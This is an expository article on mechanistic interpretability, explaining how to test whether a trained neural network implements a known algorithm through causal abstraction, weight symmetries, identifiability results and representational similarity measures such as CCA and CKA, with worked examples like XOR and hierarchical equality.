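# Whether a trained neural network can be shown to match a known algorithm

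## What it means for a network to carry out a known algorithm

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. Training changes those numbers little by little until the outputs are right on a large set of examples. People design this procedure, but as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out, they do not decide what the network learns. A network that adds numbers correctly may use a textbook method or one that nobody has written down. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies the internal workings of trained networks, often report that a network "implements" some known algorithm. This is a stronger claim than that the network's answers are right, and anyone who wants to check it first has to know what else it asserts.

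### Layers, units, weights and activations

The simplest networks compute in layers of units, which many authors call neurons. On any given input, each unit has a single numerical value, its activation. Each unit multiplies every activation in the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products (often with a constant), and applies a fixed function to the sum. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If *x* is the row of activations in one layer and *W* is the table of weights leading out of it, the next layer is ReLU(*xW*). Each entry of *W* is the strength of one connection, as *Compiling to linear neurons* (2025) explains for the case without ReLU. The layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers. The weights are fixed after training, but the activations still depend on the input.

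Anyone with the weights can inspect all of these numbers and write out every output as a long chain of multiplications and additions, but this doesn't help them understand the method. The vision scientist David Marr gave the name "algorithmic level" to descriptions between the physical details of a system and its input–output behaviour. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, place claims about a network's algorithm at this level.

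### The same function by different steps

A function fixes which output goes with which input. An algorithm also fixes the steps in between, and several algorithms can compute one function. Exclusive or (XOR) is a small example. It takes two truth values, 0 or 1, and returns 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Here are two ways to build it from AND, OR and NOT:

- First recipe: (A OR B) AND NOT (A AND B)
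- Second recipe: (A AND NOT B) OR (B AND NOT A)

| A | B | A OR B | A AND B | A AND NOT B | B AND NOT A | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column is the same for both recipes, so no test of inputs and outputs alone can tell them apart. But they behave differently when a fault holds one of the gates before the last at a constant value. If the OR gate in the first recipe sticks at 0, the output is 0 for all inputs, but no such fault can hold the output at 1. In the second recipe, a fault of this kind can hold the output at 1 but not at 0.

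XOR can be computed in many more than two ways. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, 2025) enumerated the formulas that use AND, OR and negation with at most three levels of nesting, and found 56 that compute XOR.

Trained networks with equal scores also differ internally. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 30 recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time, to report whether the number of ones so far was odd or even. All 30 reached 100% accuracy, but the smallest set of hidden units that carried the running answer had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one. This is clear evidence that behaviour does not determine a network's internals, but weaker evidence that the networks use different algorithms, since two networks could follow the same steps while one spreads a variable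 over more units.

### Algorithms as causal models

To compare a network with an algorithm, researchers need both in a common form. The usual choice is a causal model, and Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, define it as two things:

1. a set of variables, each with a list of values it can take;
2. for each variable, a rule that computes its value from the values of certain other variables, its parents.

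Variables without parents are the inputs. Running the algorithm means setting the inputs and working forward through the rules until the output has a value. One can also override a rule by holding its variable at a chosen value, as the stuck gate did, and use the remaining rules to compute what the output would have been. Below, a reference algorithm is a known procedure in this form, with a name for each intermediate variable. The two XOR recipes are causal models that give the same output for every input but have different intermediate variables.

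A network is itself a causal model with one variable per unit, so every network perfectly matches at least one algorithm, namely itself. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) acknowledges this for circuits, the parts of a network that produce a given behaviour, but calls it "not very useful". The interesting claim is that a network matches a much simpler algorithm that someone could have written down beforehand.

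The running example is a task called hierarchical equality. The input is four objects *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, in two pairs, and the question is whether the pairs are alike in being equal or unequal:

(*a* = *b*) = (*c* = *d*)

Pentagon, pentagon, triangle, triangle gives "true" because the two shapes in each pair match. Pentagon, square, triangle, square also gives "true" because neither pair has matching shapes. Pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square gives "false" because only the first pair has matching shapes. Psychologists have long used the task to test whether an animal or a child can grasp a relation between relations. Humans and chimpanzees succeed at it, but pigeons so far have not.

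The obvious algorithm has two intermediate variables: *P*, the truth value of *a* = *b*, and *Q*, the truth value of *c* = *d*. It outputs "true" when *P* and *Q* are equal, so it makes three equality judgements. *Relational reasoning and generalization using non-symbolic neural networks* (2020) describes a network designed to work this way, using the same trained weights for all three judgements.

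Other algorithms solve the task too. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, tested networks against three:

| Algorithm | Intermediate variables | What remains for the last step |
|---|---|---|
| Both equality relations | *P* and *Q* | compare *P* with *Q* |
| Left equality relation | *P* | work out whether *c* = *d*, then compare with *P* |
| Identity of first argument | a copy of *a* | all three comparisons |

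A network that matches the first algorithm also matches the second, which is the first with *Q* left unnamed. The third is an alternative to both at any given layer, because a layer that keeps only the two truth values no longer holds the object *a*.

Such algorithms can lead to different predictions about new inputs. Geiger and colleagues imagine a child who has passed the test with one pair of shapes and one pair of faces. If the child works out *P* and *Q* and then compares them, and can also tell an up arrow from a down arrow, the child should pass when arrows replace the faces. We would have no reason to expect this of a child who had memorised the answers for shapes and faces.

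### Which algorithm, where, and under what translation

Méloux and colleagues require an explanation to give the algorithm (the "what"), the part of the network that runs it (the "where"), and a mapping from the activations found there to the values of the algorithm's variables. A statement such as "this network computes hierarchical equality by way of *P* and *Q*" is therefore incomplete. Geiger and colleagues illustrate their definitions with a small network whose weights are set by hand, and it provides an example of all three.

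Its inputs *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* are each 0 or 1. The first hidden layer has four units:

ReLU(*a* − *b*), ReLU(*b* − *a*), ReLU(*c* − *d*), ReLU(*d* − *c*)

The first two are both 0 when *a* = *b*, and otherwise one of them is 1. The other two do the same for *c* and *d*. The sum of the first two activations, *p*, is therefore 1 when *a* and *b* differ, and the sum of the last two, *q*, is 1 when *c* and *d* differ. The second hidden layer holds ReLU(*p* − *q*), ReLU(*q* − *p*), *p* and *q*. The output unit adds the first two of these, subtracts 0.99*p* and 0.99*q*, and applies ReLU.

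On the input 1, 0, 0, 1, the two values in each pair differ. The second hidden layer is then 0, 0, 1, 1, and the sum is −1.98, which ReLU changes to 0. On 1, 1, 0, 1, only the values in the second pair differ, so the second hidden layer is 0, 1, 0, 1 and the output is 0.01. When the values match within both pairs, the second hidden layer and the output are all 0. An output of zero therefore means "true", and a positive output means "false".

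The full claim about this network runs as follows:

- **Which algorithm:** the one with *P* and *Q* as intermediate variables.
- **Where:** *P* is in the first two units of the first hidden layer, *Q* is in the other two, and the answer is in the output unit. The second hidden layer corresponds to nothing in the algorithm, which the definition permits.
- **Under what translation:** *P* is "true" when its two units have equal activations, *Q* likewise, and the answer is "true" when the output is not positive.

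A network carries out an algorithm if running the network and then translating its state into the algorithm's variables gives the same result as translating first and then running the algorithm. The results must also match when someone overrides a variable. The standard test is the interchange intervention, which replaces part of the network's state on one input with the corresponding part of its state on another.

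The claim becomes false if the algorithm and the units stay the same but *P* is taken to be "true" whenever the first unit is zero. On an input that begins 0, 1, the first unit is ReLU(0 − 1) = 0, so under the new translation 0 and 1 count as equal. For this reason Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, insist that whether a network implements an algorithm is "always relative to a specific *alignment*" of the algorithm's variables with the network's. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, likewise treat faithfulness as a joint property of an algorithm, a network and an alignment map. An alignment map is an invertible function that re-describes a layer's activations in new coordinates before anyone reads values off them.

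Two other tasks recur in this literature. Modular addition is addition that wraps around at a fixed number *n*, as on a twelve-hour clock, where five hours after nine is two. In indirect object identification, a language model must continue a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right next word is "Mary".

For the second of these, Wang, Variengien and colleagues proposed a three-step algorithm in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022): find all the names so far, remove any that occur twice, and output the one that is left. Sutter and colleagues used a different algorithm, with a single intermediate variable that records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. It outputs the second name for ABAB and the first name for ABBA. Both algorithms give "Mary" here, so with language, as with XOR, the right answer doesn't determine which algorithm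 the network uses.

### Too strict and too loose

The hardest part of the definition is deciding how much freedom to allow in the "where" and the translation. With too little freedom, we can miss a match for reasons unrelated to the computation. Suppose we swap the first and third units in the first hidden layer of the hand-built network above, along with their connections. Every output stays the same, but the two networks no longer match if we pair their units by number. *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (2026) makes the more general point that permuting, scaling or rotating can change how single neurons behave without changing the algorithm.

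Allowing for renumbering may not be enough. Geiger and colleagues describe a network that computes AND with two hidden units and no ReLU. Its weights rotate the pair of inputs by 20 degrees, and the output counts as "true" if the two activations add up to more than 1.8. The reference algorithm stores each input in its own variable and then computes the AND of the two.

On the input (0, 1) the activations are −0.34 and 0.94, and on (1, 1) they are 0.60 and 1.28. If the first unit carried the first input, copying its value from the (1, 1) case into the (0, 1) case would turn the answer to "true". The new sum is only 1.54, so the answer stays "false" and the match fails. But if we describe the same two activations in coordinates turned back by 20 degrees, without changing the network, the coordinates are exactly the two inputs and the match is perfect.

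A definition that puts no limit on the alignment map is too permissive. Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that any network matches any algorithm under such a definition, given fairly mild assumptions.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* illustrates a doubtful match with a circuit that solves hierarchical equality using two intermediate variables. One records whether *a* = *b* and has no effect on the output. The other computes the whole answer from all four inputs in a single step, and the output copies it. No variable in the circuit stands for *c* = *d*, but if *Q* is defined as "the two variables agree", the circuit matches the algorithm with *P* and *Q*. Under this translation, setting *P* means replacing the second variable's rule with one that depends only on *c* and *d*, rather than overwriting a value.

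Geiger, Harding and Icard count this circuit as an implementation of the algorithm, provided the definition admits translations of that kind, because the match can be used to answer every question about what would happen if *P* or *Q* were different. They acknowledge the intuition that the circuit does not really use the algorithm, as many people would say, but they fault the explanation instead. If a translation is foreign to the way a system works, it gives little reason to expect the match to hold on untried inputs.

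## What stays the same when units are relabelled or the basis changes

Two networks can have different weights and still give the same output on every input. In the last section's example, swapping two hidden units of the hand-built network, along with their connections, changed no output. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, survey such changes to the weights, which they call symmetries. Applying one symmetry after another gives a further symmetry, and every symmetry has an inverse, so a network's symmetries form a mathematical group. An invariant is a quantity that keeps its value under every change in the group.

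A claimed match between a network and an algorithm should therefore rest on invariants. Which quantities are safe depends on the architecture.

### Linear layers

Layers with no ReLU or other activation function between them have the largest group of weight changes that preserve the output. From here on, activations are column vectors and weight matrices multiply them from the left. A two-layer linear network with input *x* then has hidden vector *W*₁*x* and output *W*₂*W*₁*x*. For any invertible matrix *Q*, replacing *W*₁ with *QW*₁ and *W*₂ with *W*₂*Q*⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged, because *Q*⁻¹ and *Q* cancel in *W*₂*Q*⁻¹*QW*₁*x*. Only the hidden vector changes, to *QW*₁*x*, which is the old vector written in a different basis.

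Suppose *W*₁ is the identity matrix, so the hidden vector equals the input, and the readout *W*₂ is (1, 1), which adds the two coordinates. Let *Q* be diag(10, 0.1), which multiplies the first coordinate by 10 and the second by 0.1. The new readout is (0.1, 10).

| Input | Hidden vector before | Hidden vector after | Output, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (10, 0) | 1 |
| (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (−10, 0) | −1 |
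| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 0.1) | 1 |
| (0, −1) | (0, −1) | (0, −0.1) | −1 |

All four hidden vectors had length 1 before the change, and now two of them are a hundred times as long as the other two. The vector for (0, 1) used to be 1.41 away from the vectors for (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and 2 away from the vector for (0, −1). Now its nearest neighbour is the vector for (0, −1), 0.2 away, although the two inputs have opposite outputs. The angles between these four vectors stay the same only because the vectors lie on the axes. The hidden vectors for (1, 1) and (1, −1) start at right angles and end up about one degree apart.

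An invertible change of basis *Q* preserves the rank of the hidden vectors, meaning the number of dimensions they span. It also preserves anything a linear readout can recover from them, since the readout can absorb *Q*⁻¹. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) point out in *Not all solutions are created equal* that, because *Q* preserves rank, such changes can turn any optimal two-layer linear network into any other only when inputs and outputs have the same dimension and the task has full rank.

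When a matrix maps a space to itself, its eigenvalues also stay the same under a change of basis. For example, a linear recurrent network multiplies its hidden state by the same matrix *A* at each step, and in the new coordinates that matrix is *QAQ*⁻¹. If *A* has an eigenvalue of 1/2, some component of the state halves at every step, whichever basis is used. For a matrix between two different layers, only the rank is guaranteed to stay the same, because each layer can have its own *Q*.

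### Layers with an activation function

Most layers have an activation function, so a change of basis has to pass through it. In *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) worked out when this is possible. They looked for the invertible matrices *A* for which some matrix *B* satisfies σ(*Ax*) = *B*σ(*x*) for every *x*, where σ is the activation function. The next layer can then undo *B*.

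For ReLU, *A* can only permute the units and multiply each one by a positive number. Rescaling works because ReLU(*cx*) = *c* ReLU(*x*) for any positive *c*. The matrix diag(10, 0.1) is one such rescaling, so distances between hidden vectors can still change with ReLU units, as they can without them. Sigmoid units, whose S-shaped function runs from 0 to 1, allow only permutations. With tanh, a similar curve from −1 to 1, one can also flip the sign of a unit's incoming and outgoing weights, because tanh(−*x*) = −tanh(*x*).

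Rotating vectors before a ReLU can change the network's output in a way that the next layer's weights cannot undo. For example, (1, −1) and (1, −2) both become (1, 0) after ReLU, so the next layer gives them the same output. If we rotate them by 45 degrees first, they become (1.41, 0) and (2.12, 0) after ReLU, and a linear readout cannot give these two the same output unless it ignores the first unit. Similarly, according to *GaugeQuant* (2026), a rotation of the hidden units between attention layers in a language model cannot be fully absorbed into the weights.

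### Attention heads

Most language models are transformers, which split a text into tokens (words or parts of words) and keep one vector for each. Attention heads carry information from one position to another. A head multiplies the vector at position *m* by a matrix *W*<sub>Q</sub> to get a query and the vector at position *n* by *W*<sub>K</sub> to get a key. The inner product of query and key (the sum of the products of matching coordinates) determines how much position *n* contributes to the result at position *m*. The head multiplies the vector at position *n* by a third matrix, *W*<sub>V</sub>, to get the value that position contributes. A fourth matrix, *W*<sub>O</sub>, converts the weighted sum of values into the head's output.

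The query and key matrices affect the result of attention only through the product *W*<sub>Q</sub>ᵀ*W*<sub>K</sub>. We can therefore multiply *W*<sub>Q</sub> by any invertible matrix *U*, and *W*<sub>K</sub> by the transpose of its inverse, without changing the result. The value and output matrices can be changed in a similar way, and *On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026) concludes that only their product can be determined from what attention computes. It therefore makes sense to study these two products, but little sense to interpret a single coordinate of a query or a value.

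*Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) starts from a theorem that a basic attention layer has no other symmetries. If two such layers compute the same function, they have the same number of heads and can differ only in the order of the heads and in these invertible matrices. The theorem assumes that the weight matrices have full rank and that no two heads share a query–key product, which is true of almost all weight settings.

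The way a model encodes token position can shrink the group. Older models add a fixed vector for each position to the input, and Tran and colleagues show that this does not change the symmetries. Many newer ones use rotary encodings, which group the coordinates of queries and keys into pairs and rotate each pair by an angle proportional to the position. This puts a rotation between *W*<sub>Q</sub>ᵀ and *W*<sub>K</sub>, so *U* no longer cancels unless it commutes with that rotation. The remaining freedom is one rotation and one scaling factor for each pair. *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026) counts *D* free numbers for a head of dimension *D*, so a head with 64 dimensions has 64 instead of 4,096. Different pairs rotate at different speeds and cannot be mixed, so it is meaningful to ask which pair carries a signal. Rotary encodings do not change the value–output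 freedom.

In some models, several heads share one set of keys and values. *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (2026) proves that the heads in such a group must also share their invertible matrices.

### The residual stream

Each attention head and each block of hidden units in a transformer reads from the residual stream, a running vector for each token, and adds its result back. We can rotate this vector without changing the network's output if we also rotate the output of every matrix that writes to it and undo the rotation in every matrix that reads from it. ("Rotation" here includes reflections.) As *ARO* (2026) notes, the same rotation has to apply to the embeddings that turn tokens into vectors, to all layers and to the final output matrix, because they all share the stream. *SliceGPT* (2024) uses a different rotation at each layer, but has to insert an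 extra matrix into the stream to convert between them.

Normalisation limits which changes of basis in the residual stream leave the network's output the same. Before each block, RMSNorm divides the stream's vector by its length (up to a constant). A rotation preserves length but a matrix such as diag(10, 0.1) doesn't, so rotations are allowed but not all invertible matrices are. Models usually multiply each coordinate by a learned factor after normalising, which would break the symmetry even for rotations. *QuaRot* (2024) avoids this by first moving these factors into the next weight matrix.

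LayerNorm, an older method, also subtracts the average of the coordinates. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this singles out the direction (1, 1, …, 1), which a general rotation would move. Permuting the coordinates is still allowed because it leaves that direction in place. To rotate a LayerNorm model, *SliceGPT* first absorbs the subtraction into the neighbouring weights, which turns the model into an equivalent one with RMSNorm.

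### What each change preserves

Researchers often compare representations using the Gram matrix, the table of inner products between the activation vectors of every pair of inputs. It determines the vectors' lengths and the distances and angles between them. Han (2026), in *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes*, rotated the activations of one layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model. The summed squared difference between the old and new activations reached about 700,000, while a comparison based on Gram matrices showed no difference.

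| Change | Where it leaves the function alone | What survives | What does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relabelling | units with the same activation function | Gram matrix, distances, each unit's tuning, sparsity, rank, eigenvalues | the numbering of the units |
| Relabelling and positive rescaling | ReLU units | which inputs activate a unit, sparsity, rank, eigenvalues | Gram matrix, distances, angles |
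| Rotation | residual stream with RMSNorm | Gram matrix, distances, rank, eigenvalues | single-unit tuning, sparsity |
| Any invertible matrix | between linear layers | rank, eigenvalues, what a linear readout can recover | Gram matrix, distances, angles, single-unit tuning, sparsity |
| Any invertible matrix inside a head | basic attention | query–key product, value–output product | the four separate matrices, lengths of queries, keys and values |

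A unit's tuning is how its activation depends on the input, and sparsity is the share of activations that are zero. The eigenvalues here are those of a matrix that maps the layer's space to itself.

Which quantities are safe to compare depends on the part of the network. The Gram matrix works well for the residual stream but poorly for ReLU units, where rescaling changes it. Sparsity is a good measure for ReLU units and a poor one for the residual stream.

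### When the units are special

A layer's individual coordinates have no special status if its symmetries include all rotations. Otherwise, they may form what researchers call a privileged basis, a set of directions that the architecture sets apart. For ReLU layers, Godfrey and colleagues showed that the symmetries are exactly the invertible matrices that map the set of positive half-axes, one per unit, onto itself. Conversely, if every ReLU symmetry maps some finite set of half-lines onto itself, each of those half-lines runs along a unit's axis, in either the positive or the negative direction.

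They tested the idea on small image classifiers with about 87% accuracy. They multiplied the weights of one layer by a random matrix, froze the network up to that point, and retrained the later layers. The networks lost much less accuracy with a random permutation and rescaling than with a random rotation. In another experiment, they counted how many units respond to a concept that people can recognise. Rotating the activations reduced this number in a standard ResNet-50, an image classifier with ReLU, but not in two networks without an activation function at the same place. These results support studying single units in ReLU layers, though a privileged basis does not guarantee that each unit stands for one variable of an algorithm.

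Training can favor a basis even where the architecture does not. Plain gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the gradient, the slope of the error with respect to that weight. If we rotate the weights, the gradient and the step rotate with them. Adam, a widely used training method, divides each coordinate's step by a running estimate of its typical gradient size. On the first step, it moves every coordinate with a nonzero gradient by about the same amount. For a gradient of (5, 0), the step points along (1, 0). If we rotate the gradient to (3, 4), a step that rotated with it would point along (0.6, 0.8), but Adam's step points along (1, 1).

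*An Isometric Stochastic Optimizer* (2023) concludes that two transformers whose residual streams differ by a rotation produce the same outputs at every step of training by gradient descent, if they receive the same data in the same order. This does not hold for Adam. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, measured the effect in attention heads by training pairs of transformers that initially computed the same function, with queries and keys rotated in one of them. Under Adam, the two diverged at the first step, and by the end of training their query–key products differed by 56%. The gap at the first step was about ten thousand times the gap produced by a tiny random change to the weights, so rounding error doesn't explain it.

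The basis also affects how well Adam works. *Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (2024) reports that a 125-million-parameter GPT-2 model did significantly worse when Adam trained it in randomly rotated coordinates. That rotation mixed weights from the whole network, so the result is only indirect evidence about the residual stream. Rotating the residual stream of a trained model doesn't change the model's function, but the coordinates it was trained in may still carry information about how it works.

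### When equal outputs fix the parameters

The changes described so far preserve a network's function. If any two networks with the same function must differ by one of these changes, the parameters are identifiable up to the group the changes form.

Sussmann's classic 1992 theorem concerns tanh networks with one hidden layer and no redundant units. If two such networks give the same output for every input, they have the same number of hidden units, and permuting units and flipping signs can turn one into the other. With three hidden units there are 6 orderings and 8 choices of sign, so exactly 48 weight settings give the same function. Fefferman and Markel (1993), in *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net from Its Output*, proved a similar result for tanh networks with many layers. Typical networks satisfy the conditions of their result, which exclude special cases such as weights that are zero or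 whose ratios are simple fractions. Vlačić and Bölcskei (2019), in *Neural Network Identifiability for a Family of Sigmoidal Nonlinearities*, extended the theory to other S-shaped activation functions.

ReLU networks can also have hidden symmetries, which are symmetries other than permutation and rescaling. For example, a single unit that computes ReLU(*ax* + *b*) outputs zero for every input both when *a* = 0, *b* = 0 and when *a* = 0, *b* = −1, but no rescaling turns one setting into the other. Zhao and colleagues review several results that limit hidden symmetries. One is that when every layer is wider than the input, a substantial set of weight settings has none. Experiments by Grigsby and colleagues suggest that hidden symmetries become rarer in wider networks and more common in deeper ones.

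These theorems require two networks' outputs to be exactly equal on every real-valued input, so they are consistent with one task allowing many algorithms. Two networks that compute XOR need to have the same rounded outputs on only four inputs. Limited data also allows more changes to the weights without changing the outputs on that data. For example, if the third input is always zero, the weights leading out of it can be anything.

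Tran and colleagues tested whether separately trained networks become alike once their symmetries are matched. They averaged the weights of two networks in varying proportions and measured how much the error rose. Averaging unmatched networks usually fails because unit 5 in one may do the same job as unit 9 in the other. In small transformers with only the first attention layer retrained from scratch, matching the order of the heads left 62% to 91% of the rise in error. Also matching the invertible matrices inside each head left 7% to 12%. When whole models were trained from scratch, the method worked only on small datasets. On large ones such as ImageNet and WikiText-103, the error still rose, either because the networks really differ or because the procedure missed the best match.

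### When equal outputs fix the representation

A weaker kind of identifiability allows the two networks to have different architectures and concerns only the last hidden layer. In many classifiers and language models, this layer's output for an input *x* is a vector *f*(*x*). These models also have a vector *g*(*y*) for each possible label or next token *y*, and use the inner product *f*(*x*)·*g*(*y*) as the score, or logit, of *y*. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities *p*(*y*|*x*) by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the sum of the exponentials.

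Comparing any label *y* with a fixed label *y*₀ removes that sum:

log *p*(*y*|*x*) − log *p*(*y*₀|*x*) = *f*(*x*)·(*g*(*y*) − *g*(*y*₀))

If a second model with vectors *f*′ and *g*′ gives the same probabilities, the left side is the same for both. With as many equations as *f*(*x*) has dimensions, this gives *Lf*(*x*) = *L*′*f*′(*x*), where the rows of *L* and *L*′ are differences between label vectors. If *L* is invertible, *f*(*x*) = *L*⁻¹*L*′*f*′(*x*) for every input. The two representations therefore differ only by a linear map, which is invertible if the vectors *f*(*x*) span the whole space. This result, called linear identifiability, requires more labels than dimensions. Language models such as GPT-2, which has about 50,000 tokens and at most a few thousand dimensions, easily meet this requirement. But the theorem doesn't cover earlier layers, where most of an algorithm's intermediate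 variables would be.

### Nearly equal outputs

Separately trained models never have exactly equal probabilities. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) found that nearly equal probabilities do not guarantee similar representations. They measured closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for equal distributions and gives little weight to labels that are improbable under the first model.

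The proof uses a model whose label vectors have equal length and point in different directions, with each input's vector close to the vector of its correct label. A second model has the same label vectors but assigns them to the labels in a different order, and each cluster of inputs moves with its label's vector. As the label vectors get longer, both models put almost all the probability on the correct label, and the KL divergence between the models shrinks towards zero. But for some reorderings, no linear map turns one arrangement into the other. In a simulation, lengthening the label vectors from 3 to 18 lowered the divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the mean canonical correlation, a score that reaches 1 when two representations are linearly related, stayed at or below 0.001.

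Two trained image classifiers with two-dimensional representations had almost the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18, but one placed trucks between cars and ships and the other between cars and horses. The correlation between their representations was 0.55. Models with nearly equal loss can therefore have different representations. The pair is weaker evidence that this is also true of models with nearly equal distributions, because the KL divergence between these two models' distributions was above 1.1.

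A stricter measure of closeness does force the representations to be similar. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, used the logit distance *d*, the root of the average squared difference between two models' logits after centring them on zero. They proved that

mean canonical correlation ≥ 1 − *d*² / (*m*μ)

where *m* is the number of dimensions and μ is the variance of the logits in the direction where they vary least, among the *m* directions available to them. If the logits hardly vary in some direction, even a small distance guarantees little.

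If no label ever has a probability below some τ, the KL divergence also limits *d*, because *d*² is at most 4(log τ)²/τ times the divergence. This bound has almost no practical use. With τ = 0.00001, a generous minimum for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a divergence of 0.0001 still allows *d*² to be as large as 5,300.

The difference matters for distillation, in which a student model learns to reproduce a teacher's outputs. On an artificial task with seven labels, students trained on the KL divergence matched the teacher's accuracy of 99.9%, but their representations had a correlation of only 0.58 with the teacher's. Students trained on logit differences had the same accuracy and a correlation of 0.999. On a dataset of bird images, a linear classifier trained to read attributes such as crest colour from the KL-trained students' representations did little better than chance, about 3%, even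 though these students were the best at naming the birds.

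## Measures that compare the activations of two networks

Two separately trained networks have their units in different orders, and one may have more units than the other, so we can't compare them by subtracting one network's activation vectors from the other's. Similarity measures therefore ignore certain changes to the activations. Each measure treats two sets of activations as having the same structure if they differ only by the changes it ignores.

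To compare two layers, we run both networks on the same *n* inputs. Let *X* be the table of activations in one layer, with a row for each input and a column for each unit, and let *Y* be the table for the other layer. We subtract the mean from each column. Below, ‖*M*‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of *M*.

### The main measures

The simplest method is linear regression. We predict every unit in *X* from all the units in *Y* and report the share of the variance that the prediction explains:

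*R*² = 1 − min ‖*X* − *YB*‖² / ‖*X*‖²

The minimum is over all matrices *B*. An invertible change of basis in *Y* has no effect, because *B* can absorb it, but a change of basis in *X* can alter the score.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) treats both layers alike. It finds the weighted sum of the units in *X* and the weighted sum of the units in *Y* that correlate most strongly over the inputs, then repeats the search among sums that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The score is the mean of these correlations, or of their squares. An invertible change of basis in either layer doesn't change the score, so two layers count as the same if a linear readout can recover the same quantities from both. Two variants are SVCCA, which first discards the directions with the least variance, and PWCCA, which gives some correlations more weight than others.

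Orthogonal Procrustes distance allows only rotations *R* (again including reflections):

min ‖*XR* − *Y*‖

The Procrustes distance between two networks' activation matrices, *X* and *Y*, is zero when we can rotate one set of activation vectors to match the other exactly. Dividing *X* and *Y* by their norms first removes differences in overall size.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience. For each network, we list the distance between the activation vectors for every pair of inputs. The score is the correlation between the two lists, usually a rank correlation. *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (Khaous and Wisniewski, 2026) points out that the definition doesn't specify which distance or correlation to use.

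Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares Gram matrices instead of distances. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed it for neural networks. The linear version is

CKA = ‖*Y*ᵀ*X*‖² / (‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖)

Linear CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two Gram matrices, *XX*ᵀ and *YY*ᵀ, when each is written out as a list of numbers. Like Procrustes distance on normalised tables, it is unaffected by rotations and overall scale. A nonlinear version, RBF CKA, replaces each inner product with a function that decreases with distance, which gives nearby pairs of inputs more weight.

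Unit matching, which Li and colleagues used in 2015, differs from the measures above in treating individual units as special. We correlate every unit in one layer with every unit in the other, pair them up to maximize the sum of the correlations, and report the average. Soft matching lets a unit divide its weight among several partners, which helps when the layers have different widths. Renumbering the units doesn't change the result, and neither does positive rescaling, because correlation does not depend on scale. These same changes preserve the function of a ReLU layer.

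We can illustrate the differences with the two-unit linear network from the last section, whose hidden vectors were (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). We compare its hidden layer with a copy rescaled by diag(10, 0.1) and a copy rotated by 45 degrees.

| Measure | Changes it ignores | Rescaled copy | Rotated copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | any invertible matrix in the predicting layer | 1 | 1 |
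| CCA | any invertible matrix in either layer | 1 | 1 |
| Procrustes distance, normalised (0 means identical) | rotation, overall scale | 0.76 | 0 |
| Linear CKA | rotation, overall scale | 0.71 | 1 |
| RSA, straight-line distance | rotation, overall scale, anything else that keeps the order of the distances | 0 | 1 |
| RSA, cosine distance | rotation, the length of each vector | 1 | 1 |
| Unit matching | renumbering, positive rescaling of each unit | 1 | 0.71 |

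For the rescaled copy, *X*ᵀ*X* is diag(2, 2), *Y*ᵀ*Y* is diag(200, 0.02) and *Y*ᵀ*X* is diag(20, 0.2). CKA is therefore 400.04 / (2.83 × 200), or about 0.71.

The two RSA scores differ greatly. In the original layer, the two pairs of opposite vectors are the most distant. After rescaling, one of these pairs is the most distant and the other is the closest, so the rank correlation is zero. Cosine distance depends only on angles, which rescaling does not change for these four inputs, so its rank correlation is one.

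CKA scores fall when a network's units are rescaled by different factors, so CKA can show a false difference between ReLU layers. Unit-matching scores fall when the activations are rotated, so unit matching can show a false difference between residual streams in networks with RMSNorm.

A rotation of a network's activations can matter to a researcher who studies single units, even if it does not change the network's function. Raju (2026), in *Geometric Stability*, measured how closely the distances between inputs agree when they are computed from random halves of a layer's units. Rotating one representation to align its axes with its directions of greatest variance lowered this agreement from 0.903 to nearly zero, while CKA with the original stayed at 1.000.

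### The case against ignoring all invertible maps

CCA ignores invertible linear maps, any of which can be harmless between linear layers. Kornblith and colleagues still rejected it for three reasons, one of which is a theorem about wide layers. If a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs, and its activations are linearly independent, some invertible matrix turns its table of activations into that of any other such layer. A measure that ignores invertible matrices must therefore give all these layers the same score. With our four inputs, any two layers whose centred activations span three dimensions have a CCA score of 1, whatever they compute.

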